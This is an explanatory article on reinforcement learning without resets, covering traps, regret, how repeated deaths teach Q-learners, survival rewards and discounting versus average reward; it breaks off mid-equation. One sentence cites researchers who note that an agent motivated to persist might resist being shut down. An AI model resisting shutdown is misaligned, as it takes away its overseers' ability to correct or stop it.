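# Episodic and single-lifetime learning: how agents learn long-term goals when mistakes cannot be repeated

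## Learning in episodes and learning in one lifetime

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Most such systems learn by repeating a task, often many thousands of times, with their surroundings reset after each attempt. A machine at work in a real building goes through one continuous run of events, and anything it breaks stays broken. This difference matters most for actions that bring rewards at first but later cause a loss nobody can repair, because a system that cannot restart can make such a mistake only once and so cannot learn by repeating it.

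### The basic vocabulary

At each step, a robot learning to tidy a home receives an observation (a camera image, a battery reading), takes an action (roll forward, grip a cup) and receives a reward, which is a number, such as 1 for every object it puts in its proper place. The learning system is called the agent. Everything that responds to its actions is called the environment, which by convention includes the robot's own wheels and motors.

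The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if the battery wears out with use, the state has to include that wear.

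A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. This total may be infinite if the run never ends, so theorists either multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, or use the average reward per step.

The agent does not know the environment's rules at the outset. It has to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results in order to find out about them, and it has to exploit what it already knows. As *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes the problem, the algorithm learns from a stream of data while its own decisions influence the environment. Exploration costs reward, and regret measures the cost. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, writes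 the regret after T steps as

Regret(T) = T · g⋆ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where g⋆ is the best long-run average reward that any policy can achieve and R_t is the reward at step t. The comparison is with a policy that starts in the same place and knows the environment from the beginning. If ideal tidying earns 0.5 per step and the robot collects 400 in its first 1,000 steps, its regret is 100. A regret curve that flattens belongs to a learner that has nearly stopped losing, and a straight rising line to one that loses the same amount per step for ever.

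### Two contrasts and the word "online"

The difference between episodic and continuing problems is easy to confuse with the difference between agents that stop learning before they are used and agents that keep learning. In an episodic problem, the agent makes a bounded attempt at a task, and then the world returns to a starting state. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses the bound as a horizon H, the largest number of steps an episode can last. A continuing problem has no enforced end. Agents that stop learning before use act on a fixed policy, while others go on learning in use. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out that neither distinction implies the other.

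Real systems show that learning in use does not by itself make mistakes final. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from games that end and then played with a fixed policy, a pattern that Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call "train-then-fix". They contrast it with two commercial systems that learn in use. Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers release an updated model every one and a half to two hours, yet the training objective treats each suggestion as a complete one-step problem with a single reward. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders also learns from live results, but each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Even so, the system can recover from a poor match, which leaves a driver in the wrong district for an hour or so.

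The word "online" adds to the confusion because papers use it differently. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses "online learning" for learning from new experience that the agent gathers by interacting, as opposed to offline learning from a fixed dataset. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses it for predicting a sequence item by item while keeping regret small, even if an adversary picks the sequence. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, uses "online-style" for algorithms that update from one or a few steps at a time, without waiting for a whole episode. Meinert and colleagues mean learning that continues during deployment.

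From here on, online learning means learning while acting, where every lost reward counts against the learner. Online learning can still have resets. For example, *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) sums an online learner's regret over K separate episodes.

### What a reset supplies

A reset is an outside intervention that returns the world to a starting state. Standard theory assumes that resets are available. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, note that typical implementations run thousands or millions of trials, each of which requires a reset. Resetting a simulator takes almost no effort, but with a physical robot, a person has to do the work or an engineer has to build a mechanism for it.

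The most obvious benefit of learning in episodes is that the agent can face the same situation many times and compare where different actions lead. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that an agent with neither resets nor a reliable way of undoing its actions cannot estimate the expected sum of rewards it is supposed to maximise.

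A reset can also replenish resources, reverse changes to the environment and free the agent from a bad state, as Meinert and colleagues observe. This breaks the link between an early action and its later consequences. The end of an episode is also useful in itself, as a time to consolidate what the agent has learned or change its behaviour. But the label "episode" in a log is weak evidence that a boundary matters. On Meinert and colleagues' account, a boundary matters only if the learner depends on the signal that marks it, or if the reset restores a state, allows repeated sampling or erases consequences.

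Resets also give an agent the situations it needs for practice. A robot learning to close a door needs the door to be open at the start of each attempt. If nobody opens it, the robot has to learn to do that too, although the task reward gives it no reason to. Sharma and colleagues suggest that resets keep an agent close to its starting and goal states, where it gets useful experience. In their simulations, for example, a robot gripper left to run for long periods drifted towards the corners of its table.

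Resets come in degrees, and Sharma and colleagues give a scale for them. At each step the environment follows its ordinary rule with probability 1 − ε and jumps to a starting state with probability ε:

p̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) · p(s′ | s, a) + ε · ρ(s′)

Here p is the ordinary probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and ρ is the distribution of starting states. On average the agent runs for 1/ε steps before a reset.

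| Setting | Chance of a reset at each step (ε) | Average steps before a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Common episodic benchmarks (seconds to minutes alone) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| A person intervenes every few hours or days | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Single lifetime | 0 | no reset |

The size of ε, the probability of a reset at each step, affects which consequences an agent is likely to encounter. Suppose a cleaning fluid ruins a floor 10,000 steps after a robot uses it. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the chance that 10,000 steps pass without a reset is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the robot will almost never see the ruined floor. If ε is 1 in a million, the chance is 99%.

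### Two ways to score a learner

In the same framework, a learning algorithm uses all its experience so far to choose an action aₜ at every step t and to propose a policy πₜ, its best current guess at how to do the task. Sharma and colleagues define one score for the policies and another for the actions.

Deployed policy evaluation scores the guesses. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π from a fresh starting state, and let π⋆ be the policy for which J is highest. The score is the total shortfall of the successive guesses, and lower is better:

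J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

D = Σₜ ( J(π⋆) − J(πₜ) )

Continuing policy evaluation ignores the guesses and takes the average reward that the agent actually earns over its lifetime, where higher is better:

C = lim (h → ∞) of (1/h) · E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h ]

For the household robot, D reflects how well it would clean a messy home if someone switched it on there, and C reflects how clean it keeps the home where it learns. Benchmark tests by Sharma and colleagues confirmed that a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

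The two scores also treat damage differently. If a robot smashes a vase while learning, its D score falls only if the damage interferes with later practice, because each evaluation begins in an undamaged home. C does include losses from the damage, but it is a limit, so any finite period of bad performance, even a year, drops out and only permanent losses affect the score. C is therefore a reasonable test of whether an agent avoided irreversible mistakes, but regret is a better measure of how much the agent lost while learning.

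### Traps, and environments without them

Whether a mistake can be final depends on the environment. For example, a robot might have three possible states, "dock", "living room" and "foot of the stairs". From the dock, it can only move to the living room, for a reward of 0. From the living room, it can tidy on its way back to the dock, for a reward of 1, or take a risky shortcut along the landing that leads to the foot of the stairs, for a reward of 2. Once at the foot of the stairs, it stays there and receives a reward of 0 at every step.

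The foot of the stairs is a trap, a state from which the agent can never again earn as much as it could before. Going back and forth between the dock and the living room earns 0.5 per step indefinitely. The shortcut earns 2 once and then nothing, which makes it the simplest kind of unsustainable action. A robot that takes it at the first opportunity has a regret of T/2 − 2 after T steps, which keeps growing at the same rate. In a physical example from Sharma and colleagues, a fixed robot arm can push an object out of its own reach and then have no way to retrieve it.

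Regret in Boone's sense compares the fallen robot with one that started at the dock and stayed upright. Bowling and Elelimy instead propose comparing what the agent earns with what other policies would earn from the situations the agent actually reaches. No policy earns anything at the foot of the stairs, so by their measure the fallen robot's average regret shrinks to zero. This measure suits their purpose of judging whether an agent adapts well to its circumstances, but it does not include the loss from the fall.

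If the household installs a ramp, the drawing gains an arrow from the foot of the stairs to the dock, and the robot can get from every circle to every other. Theorists call such an environment communicating. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) explains this assumption as meaning that it is always possible to recover after taking a wrong action once. The diameter measures how hard recovery can be. It is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. The diameter of the drawing is 2 with the ramp and infinite without it.

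Boone proves that in any communicating environment (one where the agent can get from any state to any other) with finitely many states and actions, a learner can keep its expected regret after T steps to roughly K · log T, where K is a constant that depends on the environment. The algorithm in the proof learns forever with "no reset mechanism whatsoever". An agent can therefore learn in a single lifetime as long as every mistake is reversible.

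A weakly communicating environment can also contain states that the agent leaves and cannot return to, but it has no traps. The third circle could instead be a delivery box where the robot starts, with one arrow out to the dock and none leading in. The robot leaves the box and never returns. The diameter is infinite because no policy leads back to the box, but the robot has lost nothing. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) divides the states of such an environment into passing states, which the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, and a set whose members can all reach one another.

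An infinite diameter therefore doesn't prove that an environment is dangerous. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) describes a standard taxi simulation in which no run can reach 100 of the 500 states its designers listed. A well-known algorithm that is optimistic about unseen states kept trying to reach them, and its regret grew linearly. Fruit and colleagues fixed this by changing the algorithm.

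### Why resets make death recoverable

Many standard tasks contain something like death, such as a character losing its last life or a walking robot falling over. Huang explains why these endings are not traps for the learner. He distinguishes the decision environment, in which an attempt stops at a terminal state, from the learning environment, the endless loop of attempts that produces the agent's data. In the learning environment, a terminal state is an ordinary state in which the agent spends one step. Whatever action it takes there, the experimenter's reset starts a new attempt on the next step.

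Huang's proof assumes that all starting and terminal states have the same next-state probabilities, whatever the action, and that the average episode length is finite under every policy. From any state a policy can visit, the current episode ends in finite time. Each new episode has a positive chance of reaching any other state the policy can visit, so as episodes repeat without end, one eventually does. The policy therefore returns to every state it can visit, including death, in a finite expected time. This means each policy has exactly one stable long-run distribution over states.

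A process whose episodes all have the same length could still cycle for ever without settling. Huang prevents this by occasionally inserting a blank step at the start of an episode, which varies the episode length but leaves the values of actions unchanged. The process is then ergodic, meaning that its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it began. The finite-length condition excludes some familiar tasks, such as balancing a pole with no time limit, because a good enough policy might keep the pole up for ever.

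The analysis also links the two usual objectives. For any policy, the expected reward per episode equals the average reward per step multiplied by the average episode length:

J_episode(π) = J_average(π) · E[T]

In the drawing without the ramp, if an episode ends when the robot falls or after 100 steps, the careful policy earns 50 per episode, or 0.5 per step. The shortcut earns 2 in an episode of two steps, or 1 per step. It earns far less per episode but twice as much per step, because each fall quickly returns the robot to the start. In a single lifetime, with no resets, the shortcut's long-run average reward per step is zero.

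Much of the field's experience comes from settings of this kind. Bowling and Elelimy observe that the common benchmarks, including a widely used collection of Atari games, are episodic and therefore communicating, and that researchers often cut naturally continuing environments such as Minecraft into episodes for training. For problems without episodes, theorists have usually just assumed ergodicity. Huang doubts this assumption because ergodicity requires states that recur, and a state that reliably recurs could serve as the hidden start of a new episode. He concludes that a purely continual task cannot be ergodic in the way theorists usually assume.

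## How repeated deaths teach an agent that an action is unsustainable

A reset lets a learning algorithm continue after its agent dies. The number of deaths the algorithm needs before it drops an unsustainable action depends on how quickly the effect of a death reaches the choice that led to it and, when death is a matter of chance, on how rare death is.

### The harvest example

Suppose an agent lives off a renewable stock and must choose permanently on day 1 between heavy and light harvesting. Heavy harvesting yields 3 units a day for 10 days, and then the stock collapses. The collapse ends all income, brings a penalty of 100 and kills the agent. A reset then restores the stock and returns the agent to day 1. Light harvesting yields 1 unit a day forever.

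The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. The one-step version corrects a single estimate after each step. Diekhoff and Fischer (2024), in *Recursive Backwards Q-Learning in Deterministic Environments*, write the correction as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far new information replaces the old estimate. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α = 1, so that each new estimate is the day's reward plus the best estimate for the following day. Let γ = 1 too, since with a low enough discount factor the agent would choose heavy harvesting even if it knew about the collapse. All estimates start at 0, the agent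 happens to try heavy harvesting first, and from then on it takes whichever action has the higher estimate.

In the first life, days 1 to 9 each get an estimate of 3 + 0 = 3, and day 10 gets 3 − 100 = −97. Only day 10 reflects the penalty because the agent updated the earlier days before the stock collapsed. In the second life, the update for day 9 uses the −97 from the first, so the penalty reaches day 9. With each further death, it reaches one day earlier.

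| After death | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −97 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −94 | −97 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | −91 | −94 | −97 |
| 9 | 27 | −73 | −91 | −94 | −97 |
| 10 | −70 | −73 | −91 | −94 | −97 |

Only the choice on day 1 matters, and the agent's estimate of its value rises with each of the first nine deaths, from 3 to 27. At the tenth death, the estimate drops to −70, the true value (30 units of income minus the penalty). In its eleventh life, the agent chooses light harvesting and never dies again.

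With this method, the penalty takes at least ten deaths to reach the estimate for day 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the tenth death lowers that estimate by only about 0.1, because each of the ten updates on the way back halves the penalty. The estimate does not fall below zero until the seventeenth death.

Diekhoff and Fischer show the same delay with a reward in place of a penalty. Their agent walks down a corridor, receiving a reward of 10 at the far end and −1 for each step before that. Although it takes the correct step every time, it needs six episodes to learn an optimal policy, and its estimates get worse before they improve.

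### Methods that need fewer deaths

The tenth life contains no information that the first did not. If the agent had recorded its first life, it could have gone through the record ten times in order and ended up with the same numbers after one death. This technique is called experience replay.

Going through the record backwards is faster still. *ReversedQ* (2026) attributes the delay to updating in chronological order, where each update relies on a later estimate that the current episode has not yet corrected, so it replaces the forward pass with a backward one. In the harvest example, a backward pass sets day 10 to −97, then day 9 to −94, and so on to −70 for day 1, all after the first death. For problems in which the agent has to reach a target, Chang and Bansal (2026) prove in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that a backward pass makes their learner's values exact within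 a single episode, however distant the target, if the best policy is certain to succeed. The idea predates both papers. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) describes the simplest version of its method as a special case of an earlier algorithm by Lin.

With eligibility traces, the agent doesn't need to store the episode. It keeps a fading mark on each state and action it has recently visited, and uses every new error to correct all the marked estimates at once. *Dyna-T* (2022) contrasts these multi-step updates with one-step Q-learning. If the marks fade by 10% a day, about 39 of the 100 penalty points reach day 1 at the first death, and the estimate for heavy harvesting ends at about −19, which is low enough to make the agent switch.

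A fast method can also lower the value of states that were not to blame. In a grid world from Valenzano and McIlraith's course slides, *Eligibility Traces*, an agent loses 1 point for each step and 1,000 for falling off a cliff. After one fall, an agent that learns from the total reward of an episode lowers its value for every square on its path, even those from which it could have reached safety. One-step Q-learning avoids this because it values each square by the best action available there. The problem does not arise in the harvest example because the agent has no choices after day 1.

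An agent can also use a learned model of the world to carry a penalty back to the states that can lead to it. Diekhoff and Fischer's agent records the state and reward that followed each action. When an episode ends, the agent works backwards from the final state through all the states it knows, including those it visited only in earlier episodes. This works well in their mazes because an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

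All these methods still require the agent to die at least once, because the penalty appears only when the stock collapses. Until then, in the agent's records, the unsustainable action yields three times as much reward as the alternative.

In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024) simulated this choice. They observe that episodic learning requires agents "to die again and again" to identify unsustainable actions. Their agent starts with 500 units of a resource that grows by 0.5% per step. It uses 2 units of energy per step and can gather up to 5. At the start, the stock regrows by 2.5 units per step, enough for an agent that gathers only when its energy runs low but not for one that gathers all the time. In earlier work that Payne and colleagues cite, a single agent learning in episodes became moderate after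 a few deaths and stayed so. Their own agent, which learned at every step of a single lifetime, quickly became greedy and exhausted the stock. It tried moderation only after the resource had stopped growing back. With a slower learning method, 16% of agents survived all 1,000 steps, because they had failed to learn the greedy strategy that the rewards favoured.

### When death is a matter of chance

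In the harvest example, heavy harvesting always kills the agent on the tenth day. Many dangerous actions kill only sometimes, and an agent that explores at random will take some of them even if it has already learned that they are dangerous.

Suppose an agent has ten actions in every state, one of which is fatal. It takes the best action it knows, which is safe, 90% of the time and picks one of the ten at random the other 10%. Its chance of dying at each step is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, so it survives 100 steps on average. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. If it explores only 1% of the time, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps rises to 37%, but it gathers information about other actions a tenth as fast.

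Testing whether an action is safe has a similar cost. If an action kills with probability p each time, the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, an agent has to survive so many trials that an action with that risk would have let it through only 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000

The same equation gives the agent's chance of dying during the test. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per trial, the agent has a 95% chance of dying before it finishes 3,000 trials. With resets, those trials would produce about three deaths, which the algorithm could use to estimate the risk. In a single lifetime, the agent cannot learn from its own death, and if it survives, it concludes that the action is safe.

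Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk. In the limit, it expects no danger on the course it is following, whatever the true probability of death. This is because only the agent's own death could count as evidence that the environment is dangerous, and the agent cannot learn from it.

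Suppose an agent initially thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 1% risk of death at each step. If it survives 100 steps, the probability it assigns to the risky world falls from 50% to 27%, and after 500 steps it is below 1%. The agent's reasoning is sound, because survival is evidence of safety. But if the world is risky, every agent still alive after 500 steps is wrongly confident that it is safe, and its next step still carries a 1% risk of death.

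### What has to outlive the agent

Martin and colleagues define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. An agent must observe the result of an action to learn from it, so a dead agent cannot learn that its last action was fatal. Something must remain after the death for anyone to learn from it.

In the harvest example, the experimenter keeps the table of estimates after each death and gives it to the agent in its next life. A stored policy or the weights of a neural network can serve the same purpose. A replay buffer, which stores past steps, preserves more, so a later agent can learn from the same deaths again with a better algorithm or a different penalty.

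A population can also adapt through the deaths of its members, even if no individual learns from dying. Individuals whose behaviour kills them early leave fewer descendants, so the behaviour becomes rarer. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) evolved a simulated population this way, without resets. Of 50 evolved agents sampled at the end, 9 were sustainable foragers, which held back when resources were plentiful and stayed nearby to eat later. The others did not adjust to the amount available. In another simulated ecosystem, *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) had individuals revise their own reward functions during their lives. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful later.

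Selection fails when all the candidates die together. Each of Payne and colleagues' agents contained 30 small neural networks and continually replaced the worst with offspring of better ones. All 30 networks depended on the same body and the same stock, so none survived when the agent starved. When ten such agents shared a stock, all ten died.

### Modelling mortality

Many researchers have written survival into the reward itself. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derives such a reward from probability. An agent's chance of surviving many steps is the product of its chances of surviving each one, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A learner that adds up rewards can therefore pursue survival if its reward at each step is

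rₜ = log P(alive at step t + 1 | state at step t)

In Yoshida's experiment, an agent on a nine-square grid has a battery that loses 1 point per step and gains 5 from food. The reward for battery level E is −(E − 60)²/1000, or 0 at a level of 60, −0.1 at 50 and −0.9 at 30. Eating poison halves the chance of survival and lowers the reward by about 0.7. The agent thus gets a graded warning well before it dies. It learned to keep its battery near 60 and avoid the poison, but it needed thousands of episodes, each ending in its death. It also needed the ability to read its own chance of survival, which Yoshida suggests evolution might provide.

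Whether rewards are positive or negative also matters. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an idealised agent that knows its environment, death is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. The agent therefore avoids certain death if all other rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative. Yoshida's rewards are never positive, but his agent has no reason to seek death because it receives zero reward when its battery is well charged and would have to pass through states with negative rewards to die.

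Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDEN*, built a larger survival environment in which an agent has to hunt pigs and collect water as its satiety and thirst levels run down. The agent's "life-limit" is the number of steps it would survive by doing nothing. Chen and colleagues compared a reward for every action, a reward only for eating and drinking, and a single penalty at death. The three gave similar results at a life-limit of 100, but at 300 they differed sharply, and rewarding every action usually worked best. This fits the harvest example, where a penalty at death is harder to learn from the longer it takes to arrive. But when Chen and colleagues made some of the frequent rewards misleading, the agents' lifetimes soon began to fall while their total reward hardly changed.

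All these agents trained with resets. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that theory needs an explicit notion of mortality. Standard agents are "eternal", meaning their interaction with the world never stops. Such an agent can learn from gaps in its history that it is sometimes switched off for a while, but no history can teach it about being switched off for good. Designers could give it a very low reward after each catastrophe, but Majeed points out that this could be a damaging way to teach, since the catastrophe has to happen first.

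In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) call an agent mortal if it has to contend with states from which no outside reset will rescue it. They suggest that such an agent would learn to keep its options open and to be wary of anything irreversible, though they acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down. Their case is mainly theoretical. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) directly compared simulated agents under irreversible death, a reset after every round, and no mortality. Irreversible death made the agents' choices depend more on the state of their bodies, but only by about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

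### Learning about death without dying

An agent can learn from a near miss if the damage shows before it becomes final. Payne and colleagues gave some of their foragers a memory of the last 25 observations, enough to see the stock shrinking. Agents foraging alone still began greedily, but they often cut back in time. The memory helped much less when ten agents shared a stock, and they lasted the full 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs. In the harvest example, the rewards contain no near miss because they stay at 3 until the last day, so the agent would have to observe the stock itself and understand what its decline meant.

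Simulation lets an agent die in a model instead of in reality. Majeed gives the example of experimental cancer drugs, where a sufficiently accurate model of the human body could rule out dangerous trials before any patient took part. But the model has to be accurate about fatal events, which the agent has never experienced, so knowledge of them has to come from outside the agent's own life. A model built only from that life would contain no deaths, and by Martin and colleagues' result it may predict a lower risk of death the longer the agent survives.

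An agent can learn that an action is unsustainable from another agent's experience. Q-learning can use any record of states, actions and rewards, whoever chose the actions, so the harvesting agent would learn as much from a single log of another agent's collapse as from its own first death. The log has to include the fatal ending and come from a world like the agent's own. Demonstrations of success are less informative, because they show one safe course without showing which departures from it are deadly. An agent that can ask a mentor for help might find out whether a particular action is sustainable before taking it.

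Inherited knowledge, such as an inborn aversion or a designer's rule, works from the first step and needs no record. But someone still had to learn it, perhaps through many deaths, and it is reliable only while the world stays the same. It is also hard to correct. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that believes stepping off a cliff may be fatal. It never steps off, so nothing it experiences can weaken the belief. If the belief is true, it saves the agent's life. But an agent with an equally strong, mistaken fear of a harmless action would never try that action, so it would never discover the mistake or any benefit it had missed.

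## How a long-run objective changes what the agent learns

In the harvest example, the agent eventually gave up heavy harvesting because its objective included all the losses from the collapse. With a different objective, the same agent could go through the collapse many times, learn to predict it exactly, and still choose the heavy harvesting that causes it.

### How an objective can hide a collapse

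Suppose the collapse ends the agent's income but adds no penalty. Heavy harvesting then earns 3 units a day for ten days and nothing afterwards, or 30 in total. Light harvesting still earns 1 unit a day forever.

The horizon is how far into the future an objective counts rewards. If every episode lasts H days, light harvesting earns H. Heavy harvesting earns 3H in episodes of up to 10 days and 30 in longer ones, so it scores better in every episode shorter than 30 days. The agent never encounters the collapse in episodes shorter than 10 days. In episodes of 10 to 29 days it does, but the reset comes before the lost income outweighs the early gains.

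Discounting limits the horizon more gradually, because a reward t days away counts only γᵗ as much as a reward today. The two choices are worth

light: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

heavy: 3 · (1 + γ + … + γ⁹) = 3 · (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)

Heavy harvesting is worth more when 3 · (1 − γ¹⁰) exceeds 1, which means γ¹⁰ is below 2/3 and γ is below about 0.960. If the collapse is more distant, γ has to be closer to 1 for the agent to avoid heavy harvesting. With γ at 0.99, the agent still prefers heavy harvesting if the stock would last more than 40 days under it.

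| Objective | Heavy harvesting | Light harvesting |
|---|---|---|
| Total over 9 days | 27 | 9 |
| Total over 20 days | 30 | 20 |
| Total over 40 days | 30 | 40 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 19.5 | 10 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | 28.7 | 100 |
| Average reward per day in the long run | 0 | 1 |

The penalty of 100 changes these rankings, but more experience cannot, because it only brings the agent's estimates closer to the numbers in the table. If the penalty falls on day 10, heavy harvesting ranks first only in episodes shorter than ten days, or when γ is below about 0.75. But a designer can add such a penalty only if they already know about the collapse.

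A low discount factor is sometimes correct. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes discounting that describes the environment from discounting that is only part of the algorithm. If something outside the agent's control ends the run with probability 1 − γ at every step, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted value. A γ of 0.9 therefore suits an agent that has a 10% chance of being switched off each day. It will last ten days on average, so it has little reason to protect the stock. The same γ is wrong for an agent that will run for years. Treating γ as a survival probability also fails if the agent's own actions affect when the run ends, as heavy harvesting does.

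### Higher discount factors, average reward and Blackwell optimality

Moving γ closer to 1 is an obvious fix, but it is hard to know how close is enough. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that the critical value of γ depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent does not know beforehand. A γ near 1 also makes values very large. Light harvesting is worth 100 at a γ of 0.99 and 10,000 at 0.9999, and the learner has to estimate these values precisely enough to detect small differences between actions.

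Moving the discount factor γ closer to 1 also weakens the guarantee on how fast learning converges. When an agent knows the environment's rules and updates all its value estimates together, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, each round removes at least a tenth of that error. At 0.9999, the guaranteed reduction is only a ten-thousandth, and at 1 this bound no longer guarantees any reduction.

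Average reward scores a policy by its long-run reward per step, without a discount factor. This is the same limit used in continuing policy evaluation. It gives the right answer in the harvest example, but no finite loss affects the limit. If every policy ends in death, all policies score 0, so a life that earned 30 scores the same as one that earned 3.

Blackwell optimality, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, breaks these ties. A policy π⋆ is Blackwell optimal if there is some threshold γ_B below 1 such that

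v_γ(π⋆, s) ≥ v_γ(π, s) for every γ from γ_B up to 1, every state s and every policy π

where v_γ(π, s) is the discounted value of policy π from state s. In the harvest example, light harvesting is Blackwell optimal, with a threshold of about 0.960. If one light harvester also pays 100 on its first day, its average reward is unchanged, but its discounted value is 100 lower at every γ, so it cannot be Blackwell optimal.

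*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite Markov decision process has a discount factor above which any policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. An ordinary discounted method with a high enough discount factor γ can therefore, in principle, find a Blackwell-optimal policy, but the threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites constructions in which the required horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is on the order of 2^(n/3) for an environment with n states, or about a million steps for 60 states. Some methods that learn without knowing the environment's rules need resources that grow with the cube of this horizon.

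Allamigeon and colleagues also derive tighter limits on the threshold, using the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the transition probabilities. An agent in an unfamiliar environment might know none of these. Choosing the highest γ a computer can represent may not work either. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that with finite precision, a γ too close to 1 can bring back the ties between policies that occur under average reward, which Blackwell optimality was supposed to break.

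### Whether discounted learning is an optimization problem

Naik and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic objection. An optimization problem needs a single score that ranks all the candidates, but a discounted-optimal policy is usually defined without one, as a policy that has the highest value in every state at once. Such a policy always exists in a small environment, because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. In a large environment it may be out of reach, because the agent has to use function approximation, meaning a neural network or other compact formula that cannot represent every possible policy.

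Suppose a robot's network treats the kitchen and the bedroom as the same place, so the robot has to choose one action for both. Turning left earns 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the bedroom, and turning right does the reverse. Neither action is better in both rooms, so the best policy the robot can represent is undefined until someone decides how much each room counts.

One option is to weight each state by d(s), the share of time that the policy spends there in the long run. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the value of the next state, and one step later the shares d(s) are still the same. Averaging over states therefore gives

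Σ d(s) · v(s) = g + γ · Σ d(s) · v(s), so Σ d(s) · v(s) = g/(1 − γ)

where g is the policy's average reward. Whatever the value of γ, the policy with the highest weighted value is the one with the highest average reward, so discounting has no effect on the ranking. Another option is to weight the states by how likely the agent is to start in them. Naik and colleagues reject this because a long-lived agent may never return to its starting states, and because it gives too much importance to the agent's early life. They recommend maximising average reward directly.

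They also warn that an agent that picks the action with the highest discounted value does not maximise average reward. In their example, going left earns 1 at once and going right earns 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the start, going right earns twice as much per step, but an agent with γ below about 0.84 always goes left.

The argument against starting states is a judgement about what should matter, and the paper's title is stronger than that argument supports. Discounted learning lacks an objective only when no starting distribution is specified. Once one is specified, expected discounted reward gives every policy a single number, so all policies can be ranked even if the agent cannot represent the ideal one.

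The start also matters in a single lifetime with traps. The harvesting agent, for example, makes its only choice on day 1. *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) adds that a discounted objective can distinguish between policies by how soon they reach a good state, whereas average reward ignores the delay. Average reward may also require a specified starting state, because in an environment with a trap, the states an agent occupies in the long run can depend on where it began.

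Even so, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) still uses the argument to reject discounting for continuing tasks. The warning about γ also still applies to an agent that acts on its discounted values, since changing γ can change which behaviour it learns.

### Reward centering

The term g/(1 − γ) also explains why values become so large as γ approaches 1. Each reward is the average reward g plus some deviation from it. The discounted sum of the constant part is g + γ·g + γ²·g + …, or g/(1 − γ), so

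v_γ(s) = g/(1 − γ) + E[ (r₁ − g) + γ · (r₂ − g) + γ² · (r₃ − g) + … ]

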